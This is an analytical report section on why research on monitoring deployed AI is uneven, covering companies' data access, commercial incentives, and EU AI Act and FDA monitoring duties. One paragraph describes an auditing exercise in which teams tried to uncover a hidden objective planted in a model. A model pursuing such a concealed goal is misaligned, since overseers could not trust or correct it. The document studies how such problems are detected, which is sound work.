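Strauss and colleagues argue that outsiders can't study deployed systems properly because companies keep the records. A company can see users' conversations, internal incident reports and the results of its own tests. Outside researchers mostly rely on incidents that reached the press and a few public collections of chats. Strauss and colleagues propose giving academics limited samples, letting accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and allowing regulators to demand anything they need.

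The NIST workshops support the claim that access is poor, but also show that companies lack data. A developer may not know how a customer uses its model, and the customer may not know what an outside supplier does with its data. Privacy commitments can prevent either from sharing logs. If a developer releases a model for anyone to download, there may be no central record of its use.

In the car industry, four of the people that Heyn and colleagues interviewed also had to treat a network as a black box. One said this was the supplier's choice, because "they don't want to tell us". A carmaker that can't see inside the network can't use an activation probe or a box monitor, however much data it has from its own vehicles.

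Access can affect what an investigator finds. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the only team without them failed. The exercise tested whether people could detect a planted problem, not how they choose research topics.

Poor access is a documented barrier for outside researchers, but something else must be limiting what companies publish. If access were the main reason for the uneven coverage, companies would publish far more than universities about problems in real use. They don't on the subjects that Strauss and colleagues counted, as high-risk areas such as medicine, finance and misinformation appear in 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones.

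### Commercial incentives

A company may prefer not to publish evidence that its product misleads patients or gives bad financial advice. Strauss and colleagues tested this only indirectly, by comparing how often companies and universities write about sensitive subjects. They split the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counts as half a paper for OpenAI. The percentages below are calculated from their totals.

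| Subject | Academic papers (of 3,578) | Corporate papers (of 1,527) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

The figures for medicine and misinformation fit the idea that companies avoid embarrassing subjects. However, many universities have medical schools, which would also produce the difference in medicine. The figures for accuracy are evidence against the idea, because the share of corporate papers about accuracy is twice the academic share, even though invented facts are embarrassing and have led to legal trouble. Companies may study a problem more if solving it would improve their products.

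The incentive explanation is hard to test because it can account both for companies studying a topic and for their neglecting it. Strauss and colleagues themselves suggest that Google DeepMind's work on privacy and security reflects a commercial interest in selling secure cloud services. A company could have similar reasons to study jailbreaks, since a widely shared example can quickly damage its reputation, while a slow decline in quality may go unnoticed.

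The subject labels are also rough. The keywords for misinformation include "spam" and "phishing", so some papers with that label may be about security. A paper about invented facts in a laboratory test may have nothing to do with monitoring.

There is better evidence that incentives affect monitoring and disclosure. Workshop participants told NIST that companies have little reason to report incidents and that some gain by keeping useful information private. Strauss and colleagues cite a press report that Google DeepMind had slowed its research releases to protect its competitive position. They found that its publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, although several universities also published less.

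It is plausible but unproven that incentives determine which kinds of monitor researchers study. Strauss and colleagues also blame a preoccupation with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, for drawing attention away from everyday use of AI. They have no data on researchers' motives that would separate the effect of this preoccupation from the effect of money.

### Legal duties after deployment

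The EU AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants. Under Article 72, the provider must have a monitoring plan and must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs. The Act doesn't prescribe a detection method or a maximum miss rate.

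These duties depend on rules for high-risk systems that don't apply yet. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The new dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education. The original date was 2 August 2026.
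- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Other parts of the Act kept their original start dates. Since August 2025, for example, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents.

According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the necessary standards and guidelines. The lack of standards that workshop participants complained about was therefore a problem for the law too. In this case, gaps in technical knowledge and guidance delayed the legal duty before it could encourage much research.

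#### Medical devices in the United States

US guidance on medical AI recommends monitoring but mostly doesn't require it. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance that says manufacturers in general "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports. The FDA's notice, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), states that the draft isn't binding and isn't yet for implementation.

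Whether a device needs a plan depends on how it reaches the market. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA typically doesn't require one for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which is for products similar to one already on sale. The FDA may require one for a new type of device on the "de novo" route, or as a condition of premarket approval, the strictest route.

The FDA has been slow to finalize the guidance. It put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. It then moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The guidance was still a draft in October 2026.

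The FDA is still gathering basic information about how companies monitor AI-enabled medical devices. In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), the agency acknowledged that companies evaluate many devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. It asked manufacturers and hospitals what they measure, which tools they use and what prompts them to investigate further. In August 2026, it also asked for comments on several possible ways to monitor medical devices that use generative AI.

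A company can be legally required to monitor a medical device for new security weaknesses, but only advised to check whether its diagnoses are getting worse. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that Congress set cybersecurity requirements in 2022 for companies seeking permission to sell connected devices. These include a plan to monitor and fix security weaknesses after sale.

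#### Whether research has followed

There is little evidence so far that these demands have changed what researchers study. The collection that Strauss and colleagues analysed ends in March 2025, less than three months after the FDA published its draft and about nine months after the EU adopted the AI Act. Mirto and colleagues' search covered another year, but few of the regulatory papers they found contribute a runtime monitor. Companies may also be preparing for the new duties without publishing their work.

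Formal requirements can influence how engineers design monitors. Interviewees told Heyn and colleagues that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, limits hardware failure rates but has no equivalent for software. Their companies therefore often based the safety case on a separate monitor that doesn't use machine learning. One interviewee objected that this makes safety depend entirely on the monitor, when it should depend on the model too. The interviews predate the 2024 guidance on AI in vehicles, so practice may have changed.

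Research on medical devices could provide a more direct test of the legal explanation. If binding duties lead to more research, papers on monitoring device security should have increased faster after 2022 than papers on monitoring device performance. Neither Strauss and colleagues nor Mirto and colleagues counted these two kinds of medical research separately, so their counts can't be used for this test.
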